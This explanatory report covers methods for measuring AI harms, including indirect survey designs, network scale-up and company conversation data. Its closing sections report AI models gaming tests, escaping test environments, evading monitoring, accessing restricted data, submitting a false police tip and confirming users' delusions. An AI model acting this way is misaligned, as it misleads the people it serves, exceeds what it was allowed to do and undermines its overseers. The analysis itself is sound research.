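Thorn removed respondents who answered too fast or failed "red herring" questions designed to catch inattention, among other checks for careless answers. This should help, but some odd results remain. Among the teenagers, 5% of boys and 2% of girls said that someone had made deepfake nudes of them, although most known victims of sexual deepfakes are female. Boys may be targets more often than people assume, or more boys than girls may have answered as a joke. The difference could also be chance, since only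 about 26 teenagers said yes.

The same small numbers make it hard to see a trend. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) found that 6% of teenagers surveyed in the autumn of 2024 had been victims, and a survey a year later found 4%. Both surveys had fewer than 800 teenagers, and a difference of two percentage points between samples of that size could be due to chance. The questionnaires and samples also differed, so the drop is not reliable evidence that the problem had shrunk.

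AI agents are a new source of false answers. They can fill in questionnaires to collect the rewards, and trick questions meant to catch inattentive people rarely stop them. Thorn cites a 2025 paper by the political scientist Sean Westwood, whose AI respondent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks. Thorn blocked suspicious connections, used software to detect automated answers and had staff read the open-ended responses every day. It says the final data came exclusively from real people, but these checks can't guarantee that, especially since AI agents have improved a great deal.

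The distortion depends on how the agents answer. An agent that picks answers at random raises the measured rate of every rare harm, as a careless human does. One that imitates a typical teenager will nearly always say no when asked about deepfake nudes, which slightly lowers the measured rate. It might say yes to more common experiences, such as seeing false information online, because it has learned that most people have them, and the survey would then partly measure the model's predictions about the public.

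### Whether AI was involved

Even honest people with perfect memories may not know whether AI played a part in a harm they report. Only 17% of the people in Sippy and colleagues' survey were confident they could spot a deepfake, and 66% were not sure. Nominet's *Awareness, Transparency, and Trust* reports that 44% of young people had seen something they thought was real and later found out was made by AI, a figure that excludes any fakes they never discovered.

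A survey's result can depend heavily on how it counts people who are unsure. When Thorn asked teenagers whether they had ever seen a deepfake nude of another young person, 7% said yes and 13% were not sure. The true share could be close to 20% if most of the unsure group had seen one, or below 7% if some of those who said yes had seen a real photograph. Thorn also asked whether anyone had made such images of them, but the published answers are only yes, no and "prefer not to say", so they don't show how many teenagers were unsure.

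Refusals of medical treatment are even harder to attribute to AI, because the patient sees only the decision. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 27.7% of disabled participants and 10.8% of the others had been refused treatment in the past two years. Among those refused, 47% of the disabled participants and 35% of the others thought that AI might have been involved or were very sure that it was. Multiplying these percentages shows that about 13% of all disabled participants and 4% of all the others suspected AI in a refusal.

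The foundation acknowledges that it is impossible to determine which refusals AI prompted. In 22.7% of cases, a doctor had declined to approve or prescribe the treatment, so it is less obvious how an insurer's software could have been involved. People who have fought with insurers for years may also be quicker to suspect AI. The survey is good evidence that disabled people have more refusals and more often blame AI for them. To find out how often they are right, researchers would need the insurers' records.

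Surveys of AI harm partly measure how much people know about AI. In the British survey, 85% of those aged 18 to 24 said they had encountered deepfakes. Public First found that 71% of the same age group said they had come across bots, synthetic media or deepfakes in the past year, compared with about a third of people aged 65 and over. Public First suggests that young people may be more confident about recognising AI material, as well as using different platforms.

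Growing awareness could also make harm appear to grow. Sippy and colleagues cite a 2022 survey across eight countries, including Britain, in which 71% of people did not know what a deepfake was. In their own British sample two years later, 83% had heard the term. Someone who saw a deepfake in 2022 without knowing the word could well have told a survey that year that they had never seen one, then reported it in 2024.

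### Victims whom surveys miss

People cannot report harms they don't notice. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute did not ask about direct experience of AI in areas such as lending, because people would probably struggle to say whether they had any. Only 24% of the public had heard of AI being used to assess loan applicants, and 18% knew it was used to decide who gets welfare benefits. The 67% figure therefore leaves out the harms of unfair automated decisions, which may be among the most serious.

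The American Foundation for the Blind found signs that people miss AI mistakes they cannot check for. Among people who use AI to describe images, 56% of those with disabilities, many of whom cannot see the image, rated the descriptions as mostly accurate, compared with 46% of those without disabilities. For AI captions, nondisabled users gave higher ratings than disabled users. One participant asked an AI tool to read the instructions on a tube of ointment, and it gave instructions to chew four tablets twice a day. The participant noticed the error because the answer was absurd. If the tool had given the wrong number of daily applications instead, they might have followed it and never known there was an error to report in a survey.

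Sexual deepfakes can also circulate without the victim's knowledge, as Thorn points out, so a teenager asked about them "to the best of your knowledge" may truthfully answer no. Other victims know but keep quiet, and Thorn lists shame, self-blame and the fear that nobody will believe them as reasons. It tried to counter these with anonymity and a reminder that what happened was not their fault. Researchers have also developed question designs that hide each person's answer.

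Thorn also asked teenagers whether they knew a victim, which is less embarrassing to answer. In its 2024 survey, 10% said they personally knew one, while 6% said they had been one. The 10% isn't a better estimate of how many teenagers are victims, because hundreds of students at one school can truthfully say they know the same victim.

Other victims are outside the sample. Thorn recruits minors through parents or carers, who must consent, and recognises that children from restrictive or unsupportive homes may be less likely to take part. These children may also be at greater risk. UNICEF's household surveys do not reach children living on the street or in institutions. The British survey covered only adults, and its report says that people with few digital skills are probably underrepresented.

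A survey of a high-risk group can find more victims, but it can miss those who have left the group. In a UN survey of more than 640 women in public-facing roles in 119 countries, 6% had been targets of deepfakes or other manipulated images (Euronews, 2026). The attackers often aimed to silence the women. If some succeeded, their victims may have left public life and would no longer belong to the group surveyed.

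People who have died cannot answer a survey, so someone else has to describe what happened. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports of harm from chatbots and includes a separate questionnaire for people reporting on someone else's behalf, with questions about their relationship to the person and how that person's behaviour changed after starting to use the chatbot. The researchers coded death by suicide as one of the harms. Such accounts can show how a death came about, although a relative may have seen only part of the conversation. They cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm, because they don't include a count of the users who had nothing to report.

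A survey could try to count suicides to which chatbots contributed by asking a random sample of adults about deaths among their relatives and close friends, but too few people would know of such a death. Suppose that chatbots contributed to 600 suicides in the United States in a year, and that 20 adult relatives or close friends of each person who died knew about the chatbot. Those 12,000 people would be spread among roughly 260 million US adults. A survey of 3,513 adults would have about a 15% chance of including at least one of them, while a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 35 false reports.

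## Do indirect questions give truer answers?

Shame can keep victims of sexual deepfakes from answering a survey honestly, and it may do the same to victims of other AI harms. Someone who sent money to a cloned voice may feel foolish. Someone who depends on a companion chatbot, or has told one about wanting to die, may have kept it secret from other people. People also hide harm they cause. A boy who made a fake nude of a classmate has an obvious reason to deny it, and so does a student who had ChatGPT write an essay.

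Promising anonymity only partly prevents false answers. *More is not always better* (Höglinger and Jann, 2018) describes a study that checked graduates' answers about poor academic results against university records. Graduates hid bad results most often from a telephone interviewer, but many also hid them in an online questionnaire.

Indirect questioning hides each person's answer even from the researchers, who can still estimate how common the behaviour is in the group.

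### Three ways to hide an answer

The statistician Stanley Warner introduced randomised response in 1965. Suppose researchers use it to find out how many chatbot users have talked to a chatbot about harming themselves. Each respondent rolls a die in private. Anyone who rolls 1 to 5 answers true or false to "I have talked to a chatbot about harming myself". Anyone who rolls a 6 answers true or false to "I have never talked to a chatbot about harming myself". The researchers never see the roll, so they can't tell which statement any one person answered.

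They do know the odds of the die. If p is the chance of getting the first statement (here 5/6) and λ is the share of respondents who answer "true", then:

estimated share = (λ + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users have had such a conversation. About 83 of them get the first statement and answer "true". About 150 of the other 900 roll a 6, get the second statement and also answer "true". That makes λ about 0.233, and the formula gives (0.233 + 0.833 − 1) ÷ (1.667 − 1), or 10%, the true rate.

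A list experiment needs no dice. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used one in May 2023 to find out how many students at a Vietnamese university had cheated with ChatGPT. A control group of 457 students read four harmless statements, such as whether they had ever received a top mark or planned to take summer courses. They reported only how many of the four applied to them. Another 467 students read the same four statements and a fifth, which said that they had cheated in assignments or tests using ChatGPT. Chance decided who joined which group, so the harmless statements should add the same amount to both averages. The difference between the averages is then the share of students who had cheated:

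2.058 − 1.821 = 0.237, or 23.7%

When the researchers afterwards put the question directly to the control group, only 9.6% said that they had cheated.

The crosswise model, which dates from 2008, presents two statements at once. An example in *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model* pairs "I have used cocaine" with "I was born in November or December". Respondents say only whether their answers to the two are the same or different. Neither reply is obviously incriminating, so a nervous respondent has no obvious safe option.

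A survey of 1,000 teenagers could pair "Someone has made a deepfake nude of me" with "My mother's birthday is in January or February", which is true of about 16% of people. If 50 of the teenagers are victims, about 8 of them will say "same" because both statements are true. About 798 of the other 950 will say "same" because both are false. Warner's formula works here too, with λ as the share who say "same" and p as 0.16. It gives a victim rate of (0.806 + 0.16 − 1) ÷ (0.32 − 1), or 5%.

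### The cost in precision

All these designs protect people by mixing their answers with noise, so they need far more respondents than a direct question. Warner's formula divides by 2p − 1. With the die, 2p − 1 is two thirds, so any chance error in λ becomes one and a half times as large in the estimate. Setting p closer to one half protects respondents better but makes the estimate less precise. At exactly one half, the answers contain no information about the respondents, and the formula divides by zero.

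List experiments lose even more precision, because most of the variation in the counts comes from the harmless statements. If 2,000 people split evenly into two groups and their counts have a standard deviation of about one, as they did in Vietnam, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.088, or almost 9 percentage points

The table compares the designs for a harm that has happened to 1% of people, assuming everyone follows the instructions and tells the truth.

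| Design | Margin of error with 2,000 people | People needed for a margin of half a point |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | ±0.4 points | 1,500 |
| Crosswise model (16% birthday question) | ±2.4 points | 46,000 |
| Randomised response (die) | ±2.5 points | 50,000 |
| List experiment | ±8.8 points | 615,000 |

If a harm affects 1% of people, a list experiment with 2,000 participants could easily estimate the rate at 8%, or at minus 5%. If Thorn had used one with the 657 teenagers in its 2025 survey, the margin of error would have been about 15 points, for a harm that 4% of them reported when asked directly.

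Estimates are imprecise even for common behaviour. The 95% confidence interval around the Vietnamese estimate of 23.7% runs from about 10% to 37%. The gap between the list experiment and the direct question is 14 points, with an interval from almost zero to about 28. Nguyen and Goto also split the students by sex and year of study, which leaves far fewer people in each group. They report that about 33% of women in the later years had cheated, 43 points more than among newly enrolled women, which implies an impossible rate of about minus 10% for the newly enrolled.

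### Tests against the truth

Researchers have usually judged an indirect design by whether it gives a higher figure than a direct question. They assume that people falsely deny embarrassing things but never falsely admit them, so the higher figure must be more accurate. But a design would also give a higher figure if it wrongly counted people who hadn't done what the question asked about.

Höglinger and Jann avoided the problem by giving people a chance to cheat and then asking whether they had. In 2013 they recruited about 6,500 Americans through Amazon's marketplace for online piecework. In one game, players privately predicted the roll of a die and claimed a $2 bonus if they were right. Honest players win one time in six, so claims above about 17% must come from cheats. By this measure, about a quarter of the players had cheated.

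Only 10% of the cheats admitted cheating when asked directly. Two versions of randomised response did little or no better. The crosswise model raised the share to almost 30%, but it also classed 10.7% of the honest players as cheats. Out of every 100 players, it therefore counted about seven of the 25 cheats and about eight of the 75 honest players as cheats. Its overall estimate of about 15% was the closest to the true rate of 25%, but more than half of that estimate came from honest players.

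In a second game the software recorded every roll, so players could see that the researchers might catch them. Only about 5% cheated, and the direct question gave an accurate estimate. The crosswise model overestimated cheating by about 8 percentage points. A negative estimate of cheating came from one version of randomised response, in which some people are instructed to tick "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. This can happen when many respondents ignore the instruction.

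A simpler test is to ask about something that has happened to almost nobody. In *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) asked members of a German online panel whether they had ever received a donated organ or had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. The crosswise model estimated the shares at 8% and 5%. Among people asked directly, none of 548 reported a transplant and two of 547 reported the disease.

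*False Positives and the “More-Is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (Wolter and Diekmann, 2021) repeated the test on 2,607 German students and 3,203 members of a Swiss panel, and added a question about dengue fever. The crosswise estimates for the three conditions averaged 10.7%.

Careless answers explain part of the error. Someone who clicks at random says "same" half the time, and the formula counts half of any group that answers this way as cases. If 10% of respondents click at random, a harm that has happened to nobody will therefore appear to have affected 5%. In the Swiss survey, 58% of those who got the crosswise questions spent less than 30 seconds reading the instructions.

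The birthday questions caused errors too. About 20% of people have a birthday between the 1st and the 6th of a month, but 27% of respondents in both surveys said that their mother did. Perhaps some were guessing. When Wolter and Diekmann used the reported shares instead of the calendar shares, the students' estimates were no longer distinguishable from zero. The Swiss estimates fell but were still too high.

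Researchers disagree about whether the crosswise model can be made reliable. Wolter and Diekmann asked respondents whether they had clicked at random, but fewer than 5% said they had, and correcting for this barely helped. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020) proposes a statistical correction instead. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, defend the design and present evidence that random clicking doesn't account for its higher figures. Schnell and Thomas report in *A Meta-analysis of Studies on the Performance of the Crosswise Model* that crosswise estimates for 141 survey items exceeded direct ones by about 4.9 points on average. That gap could reflect greater honesty, but for rare behaviour, random clicking by one respondent in ten would produce a gap of about the same size.

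List experiments did better on the organ and disease questions. In five of Wolter and Diekmann's six tests, the estimates were not significantly different from zero. The exception was an estimate that 9.6% of the Swiss panel had received an organ. Other researchers have had worse results. A list experiment in Singapore, cited by Wolter and Diekmann, estimated that 12% of people had been invited to dinner with the prime minister. In another, in New Zealand and London, researchers could check who had voted. The list did not make non-voters more honest, and it increased the share of real voters who appeared not to have voted.

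Random clicking can also distort a list experiment. People who pick a number from 0 to 4 at random will average 2, and those who pick from 0 to 5 will average 2.5, so each random clicker again counts as half a case. Designers can avoid this by offering both groups the same number of options.

The Swiss survey also suggests how often people wrongly say yes to a direct question about a serious personal matter. Depending on the condition, between 1.8% and 3% of respondents said yes to something that is true of almost nobody. After Wolter and Diekmann removed people who had rushed through the whole survey, the range fell to between 0.7% and 1.6%. If the teenagers in Thorn's 2025 survey answered as carelessly as Swiss adults on a commercial panel, errors of that size would make up a large part of the 4% it found.

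### What people hide about AI

Most research on what people hide about AI concerns students. Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools*, used the Vietnamese design with about 1,250 British undergraduates in August 2024. The list experiment suggested that 21.9% had used AI to cheat in the past year, while 8.9% said so when asked directly. The two countries' results are very similar, and both suggest that more than half of the students who cheat with AI don't admit it.

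The British gap may have a simpler explanation, though. Newton's direct question let students say that they had used AI but didn't know whether it was cheating, and 9.4% did. The list experiment had no such option. If the unsure students counted its cheating statement as true, the direct figure comparable to its 21.9% would be about 18%, and the remaining gap would be well within the margin of error. Students who admitted to cheating also described very different things, from having a chatbot write the whole essay to asking it questions when they were stuck.

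Newton's pilot also shows how easily such designs confuse people. One attention check listed several statements and asked how many were true. Only "I am a living human being" could be true, but many people answered 5 instead of 1 because it was the fifth statement on the list. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on social desirability bias, warns that techniques meant to reduce the bias can fail by confusing respondents or by making a question seem more sensitive.

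Another approach is to ask people what others do. Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago for *Underreporting of AI use* (2024). About 60% said they used AI, but they put the figure for their peers at 90%. The researchers concluded that students were hiding their own use. In a follow-up survey, students attributed the gap to shame and the fear of seeming incompetent.

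Students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, as they often do with alcohol and drugs. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, describes the 90% as the share of students who believed that the average student used AI. If that was the question, the two numbers need not match even when everyone is honest and well informed. If 60% of students use AI, the average student is a user, and all students could correctly say so. The University of Chicago instead describes the question as being about how often peers use AI.

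Some students seem willing to admit to plagiarism in an ordinary anonymous survey. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), about a third of students who had generated code with AI did so. But of the 15 who had the chance to discuss it in an interview, only one agreed.

Workers hide their use of AI too. In an experiment for *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI recommendations when an evaluator could see them doing so, although this made their work worse. They had reason to worry, because workers who judged others penalised three extra uses of AI slightly more than one wrong answer. People interviewed for *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) described removing signs of AI from their work to avoid stigma, and one avoided mentioning their AI use to older colleagues.

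People can also overstate their AI use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Imas agreed that employees might do this if their bosses want them to use AI. So there is no standard correction for hidden AI use, let alone for harm.

The studies found so far all measure what people do with AI. None uses randomised response, a list experiment or the crosswise model to estimate how many people AI has harmed. *Hidden Topics* (2026) uses language models as the respondents in its list experiments, so large samples are easy to obtain.

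Emotional dependence would probably be the best harm to start with. Suppose that 20% of people who use companion chatbots every day depend on them, but only 5% say so directly. A list experiment with 2,000 daily users would be precise enough to detect that 15-point gap. It should include an impossible item as a check, such as having used a chatbot that doesn't exist. For deepfake nudes, the noise and the false positives would each be larger than the rate researchers were trying to measure.

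### Asking about other people

The network scale-up method avoids asking people about themselves. Researchers ask respondents how many people they know who have had some experience, and divide by the total number of people they know:

prevalence = cases respondents know of ÷ people respondents know

If 1,000 respondents each know 200 people, and they know of 40 victims of voice-cloning fraud in total, the estimate is 40 ÷ 200,000, or 1 in 5,000. The method suits rare harms because a small survey collects information about so many people. Counting a victim whom two respondents know doesn't bias the result, because that person is counted twice among the victims and twice among the people known. To find out how many people respondents know, researchers can ask about a group of known size. If 1% of the population are nurses and the average respondent knows two nurses, then the average respondent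 knows about 200 people.

In 2025 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander used a version of this method to estimate how often people become delusional after talking to chatbots, and published the results in *In Search Of AI Psychosis* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to take a survey without telling them its subject, so that people with a story to tell would not be more likely to take part, and 4,156 responded. The main question was whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. About 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases in all.

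Alexander assumed that each reader had 50 relatives and co-workers, making 150 people with the friends:

4,156 × 150 = 623,400 people

77 ÷ 623,400 ≈ 1 in 8,000

Alexander rounded this to 1 in 10,000 a year, then read the readers' descriptions of the cases. Of the 66 that were clear enough to classify, six did not seem psychotic (for example, people who treated a chatbot as a romantic partner). The other 60 included 19 people who already had a psychotic illness and 19 with another risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. Another 16 had no known risk factor and had taken up strange ideas but were otherwise mostly normal. The remaining six had become fully psychotic with no known history or risk factor. Since that is a tenth of the 60, Alexander put the rate of such cases at about 1 in 100,000 a year.

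The rate therefore depends heavily on which cases count:

| Cases counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All reported | 77 | 1 in 8,000 |
| Those that fit on reading | 60 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Those without an earlier psychotic illness | 41 | 1 in 15,000 |
| Fully psychotic, no known history or risk factor | 6 | 1 in 100,000 |

The last row is also the shakiest, because a count of six could easily have been two or 13 by chance.

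To check the method, Alexander asked readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were named Michael. Their answers implied shares of 0.3% and 1.2%, close to the known rates of 0.4% and 1.3%. Researchers normally use the known rates to estimate how many contacts each person is reporting on, which here suggests about 113 (from the twins) or 138 (from the Michaels) rather than the assumed 150. Those numbers would raise the estimated rate to between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 7,500, so the assumed number of contacts isn't a serious weakness.

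But the checks can't reveal a small number of false reports. If 1% of the readers wrongly said yes, they would account for about 42 of the reported cases of AI psychosis, more than half the total. The same number of false reports of a Michael would be too few to notice among roughly 7,500 real ones.

The written descriptions are better protection against careless answers. Of the 77 cases, 60 had a description that Alexander found plausible, and someone answering carelessly is unlikely to write one. Careless answers therefore probably account for no more than 17 cases. Honest mistakes are harder to rule out. Most readers are not psychiatrists, and a friend who has a manic episode while using ChatGPT every day may well have had it anyway. The 19 people who were already psychotic show how common this uncertainty is. The survey counts people who became delusional and used chatbots, but it doesn't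 measure how many of them would have been well without the chatbots.

Alexander treated the result as a yearly rate because chatbots had been popular for "a year or so". But ChatGPT had been available for more than two and a half years, and the question covered all cases up to then. If the cases were spread evenly over that time, the yearly rate would be closer to 1 in 20,000. Chatbot use grew quickly, so more of the cases were probably recent, and the yearly rate is likely between Alexander's figure and 1 in 20,000.

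The readers were also unusual. They use AI more than most people and are more open to speculative ideas, which might raise the risk for them and their friends, but they are also richer, better educated and more familiar with how chatbots work, which might lower it. Alexander thought these differences roughly cancelled out and that the readers' friends were probably more typical than the readers themselves. He may be right, but the survey doesn't test this. He also doubted that many readers knew the same people. Overlap would not bias the rate, but the 77 reports would describe fewer than 77 people, so the estimate would be less precise.

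Hidden cases, however, lower the estimate. People generally know which of their friends are called Michael, but a friend can conceal delusions, and people who notice the delusions may not know about the chatbot. Even parents often don't know about chatbot use. *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers’ use of AI chatbots* reports that more than a quarter of parents surveyed were unsure whether their teenager used one. Alexander accepts that the estimate covers only psychosis that friends would notice.

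People with few friends are also less likely to appear in anyone's answers. If people with AI psychosis have half as many close contacts as average, the survey will miss half of them. This matters here because Alexander's own theory is that chatbots are most dangerous to isolated people for whom the chatbot has replaced most other company. Given all these errors, the true yearly rate under the loose definition could plausibly be several times higher or lower than 1 in 10,000. Alexander presented that figure only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, when no other estimate existed.

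Sexual deepfakes show how badly the method can fail when victims keep quiet. In Thorn's 2024 survey, 6% of teenagers said they had been victims (compared with 4% in its 2025 survey), and 10% said they personally knew one. If the 6% is right, someone who knows 100 other teenagers should know about six victims on average. But if each of the 10% knew one victim, the average would be only 0.1 victims, and the scale-up formula would give 0.1 ÷ 100, or 0.1%, one sixtieth of the 6%. Victims may be concentrated in certain schools, but for the average to be six, each of the 10% would have to know about 60 victims. Either most victims have told almost nobody, or many of the teenagers who said they were victims were not.

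## What do AI companies' own records show?

People who hide a harm from friends and survey researchers may still have described it to a chatbot, and the company that runs the chatbot can search those conversations. The company doesn't have to wait for anyone to recognise the harm, blame AI for it or file a report. It also knows how many users and conversations it has, so it can calculate a rate, which almost nobody outside the company can do.

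Users may not want to complain about a harmful conversation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs or taking over their decisions. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. Among conversations that users had rated, the risky ones got a thumbs-up more often than average. A system that relied on complaints would miss most of them.

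Outsiders see even less of what AI agents do. Agents are systems that carry out tasks, such as browsing websites or editing files, with little supervision. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, explaining an agent's failure requires logs of its actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and details of its tools. Voluntary reports usually leave out such sensitive material. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. Someone who saw only the final result could have thought the agent had succeeded.

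Even with full records, a company can't always explain a failure. In April 2025, an update made one of ChatGPT's models excessively flattering, and the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own may have combined to cause the problem.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of distress:

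| What the conversation contains | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so even the smallest of these shares, 0.07%, is at least 560,000 people a week. Adding the rows would count some people more than once, because one person can show several kinds of distress.

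The weekly figures don't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same users had suicidal conversations every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if different users had them each week. OpenAI could work out the true figure from its account records, but the post doesn't give it.

To find these conversations, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like and had outside mental health experts review its definitions. Its detection system then has to balance two kinds of error. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall is another name for sensitivity, the share of real cases that the system finds. OpenAI says that it has to accept some false positives to get useful recall. If we know both numbers, we can correct the result:

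true share = flagged share × precision ÷ recall

The post gives neither number, and it doesn't say whether OpenAI has already corrected the 0.15% for such errors. If it hasn't, the true share could be quite different:

| Precision | Recall | True share, if the system flags 0.15% | Users a week, out of 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.27% | 2.2 million |
| 50% | 50% | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
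| 50% | 90% | 0.08% | 670,000 |
| 20% | 90% | 0.03% | 270,000 |

A company can measure these errors better than a survey researcher, because it can have clinicians read the conversations. Precision is fairly easy to check, since reading a few hundred flagged conversations would be enough. Recall is harder to check. If the system had missed one real case for every 2,000 users it didn't flag, clinicians would have to check about 20,000 unflagged users to find ten missed cases.

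OpenAI reported 71% to 77% agreement between clinicians on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. That agreement doesn't show how accurately the system identifies users in distress.

All these percentages describe the users' condition. OpenAI also reports on ChatGPT's behaviour, estimating that an update reduced undesirable replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. The post doesn't give the rate before the update, so the share of bad replies could have fallen from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. OpenAI also tested the updated model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about these topics, and 91% of its replies met the company's standard, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce failures, so the remaining 9% isn't an estimate of how often ChatGPT replies badly to suicidal users.

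### Distorted beliefs among Claude users

Sharma and colleagues counted something closer to harm, because their main measure covers what the chatbot did as well as the user's state. They analysed 1.5 million conversations from Claude's consumer app between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small language model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the rest for several kinds of risk, each as none, mild, moderate or severe.

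The most common severe risk was "reality distortion potential", which Claude Opus 4.5 found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. A conversation qualified if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion or gave them fabricated information. In one group of conversations, users suspected that someone was watching or persecuting them, and Claude repeatedly told them that ordinary coincidences and technical glitches were proof.

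The researchers also looked for signs that a conversation had actually affected the user, such as the user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, about 1 in 2,100. That figure includes conversations in which the risk was only moderate, so it doesn't show what share of the severe cases led to real distortion. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that seemed to conflict with their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later regretted it because the messages didn't sound like them.

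Sharma and colleagues think these two percentages are probably lower bounds, since people can act on bad advice and never return to mention it. That is a good reason to expect missing cases, but the count may also include false positives. If the model wrongly flagged signs of real distortion in one in every 5,000 conversations, those errors would make up about two fifths of the 0.048%.

The published accuracy check isn't strict enough to rule this out. More than 95% of the risk grades were within one level of the human rating. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 severe conversations and 5,000 moderate ones, and the model wrongly grades 10% of the moderate ones as severe. The severe count would rise from 1,000 to 1,500, but all 500 mistakes would count as agreement because they are within one level. On the other hand, the first model kept only about 90% of the conversations with a moderate or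 severe risk, so the true rates may be about a tenth higher.

The study was also not designed to count harm from malicious use. The first model removed conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so the results would omit people who used Claude to deceive others, as well as their victims.

The results also depend on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. If programmers doubled their use of Claude, the overall rate would fall even if conversations about relationships stayed just as risky.

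This makes it risky to apply Claude's rate to other chatbots. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of reality distortion. But a companion app, whose users rarely ask about software, could have a much higher rate even if it responded exactly as Claude does.

### Why a risky conversation is not an injury

An AI company's record of a conversation ends when the user stops typing, so it may not show whether the conversation led to harm. If a chatbot tells a user that their family is plotting against them, the user may close the app and forget about it, or they may cut off their parents and stop taking their medication. The record could be the same in both cases. To count injuries, the company would have to know what the user did next, whether it hurt them and whether they would have done it anyway.

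The two companies' figures are therefore best read as counts of situations in which harm could occur. OpenAI's count includes many people who were ill before they used ChatGPT and some whom it may have helped. This is one reason its estimate is much higher than the one from the Astral Codex Ten survey, which asked about delusions that people connected with chatbots. OpenAI estimated that seven in 10,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, while the survey's estimate was one in 10,000 a year.

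Mengesha and colleagues put companies' transparency reports in their top tier of evidence, alongside crash filings. That ranking makes sense for measuring exposure, since only the companies can count conversations. For measuring injuries, the companies' records are not enough on their own. They would be much more informative if researchers could link them to medical records, or if the companies later contacted a random sample of flagged users, though both would raise serious privacy problems.

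### Tens of thousands of incidents

Companies also have records of what their models do during testing, but the public almost never sees them. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a September article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months, both in internal tests and in the real world. In each, a model had done something outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting around a restriction, leaving its test environment or trying to avoid monitoring. By comparison, the three public databases that Allmendinger and colleagues merged contained 9,001 incidents from more than ten years, covering every kind of AI.

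The difference does not measure unreported harm. Mills relied on unnamed sources, who said that most of the incidents were not known to have hurt anyone. The total includes failed attempts and tests in which the companies tried to make a model misbehave. Most of these events would not meet the OECD's definition of an incident, and many might not even count as hazards.

The total is also large because the companies run many tests. Mills gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of one experiment. Anthropic had designed the task so that the model could not complete it without escaping, so the 1.5% doesn't apply to ordinary use. But at that rate, a million such tests would produce 15,000 incidents.

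Outsiders can't tell whether tens of thousands of incidents is a high rate without knowing how many test runs the companies did. Twenty thousand incidents would be nearly 7% of 300,000 runs but only 0.2% of ten million. Mills's sources said that companies do hundreds of thousands of runs "or more", so either rate is possible.

Even so, harmless incidents can be important warnings. A model that fails to break out of a test environment today may succeed when it is more capable, or when someone configures the environment badly. OpenAI told Axios that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

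### The false murder tip

Outsiders can have a record of an AI's mistake and still not recognise it. On 18 July 2026, for example, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a public website run for the Philadelphia police, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The model was doing a test that involved interacting with randomly chosen websites, and it presented itself as someone who might know about the case.

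The tip went to spam and never reached the team that would have examined it. The police had the message from the first day, but nothing in their account suggests they knew an AI had written it. Anthropic had the information to make the connection, but it didn't find the incident until 28 September, 72 days later. It told the police on 7 October, and the department called the delay "unacceptable".

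Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) came out two days after the company told the police. It describes four kinds of model behaviour: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing restricted data without the required token or fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact".

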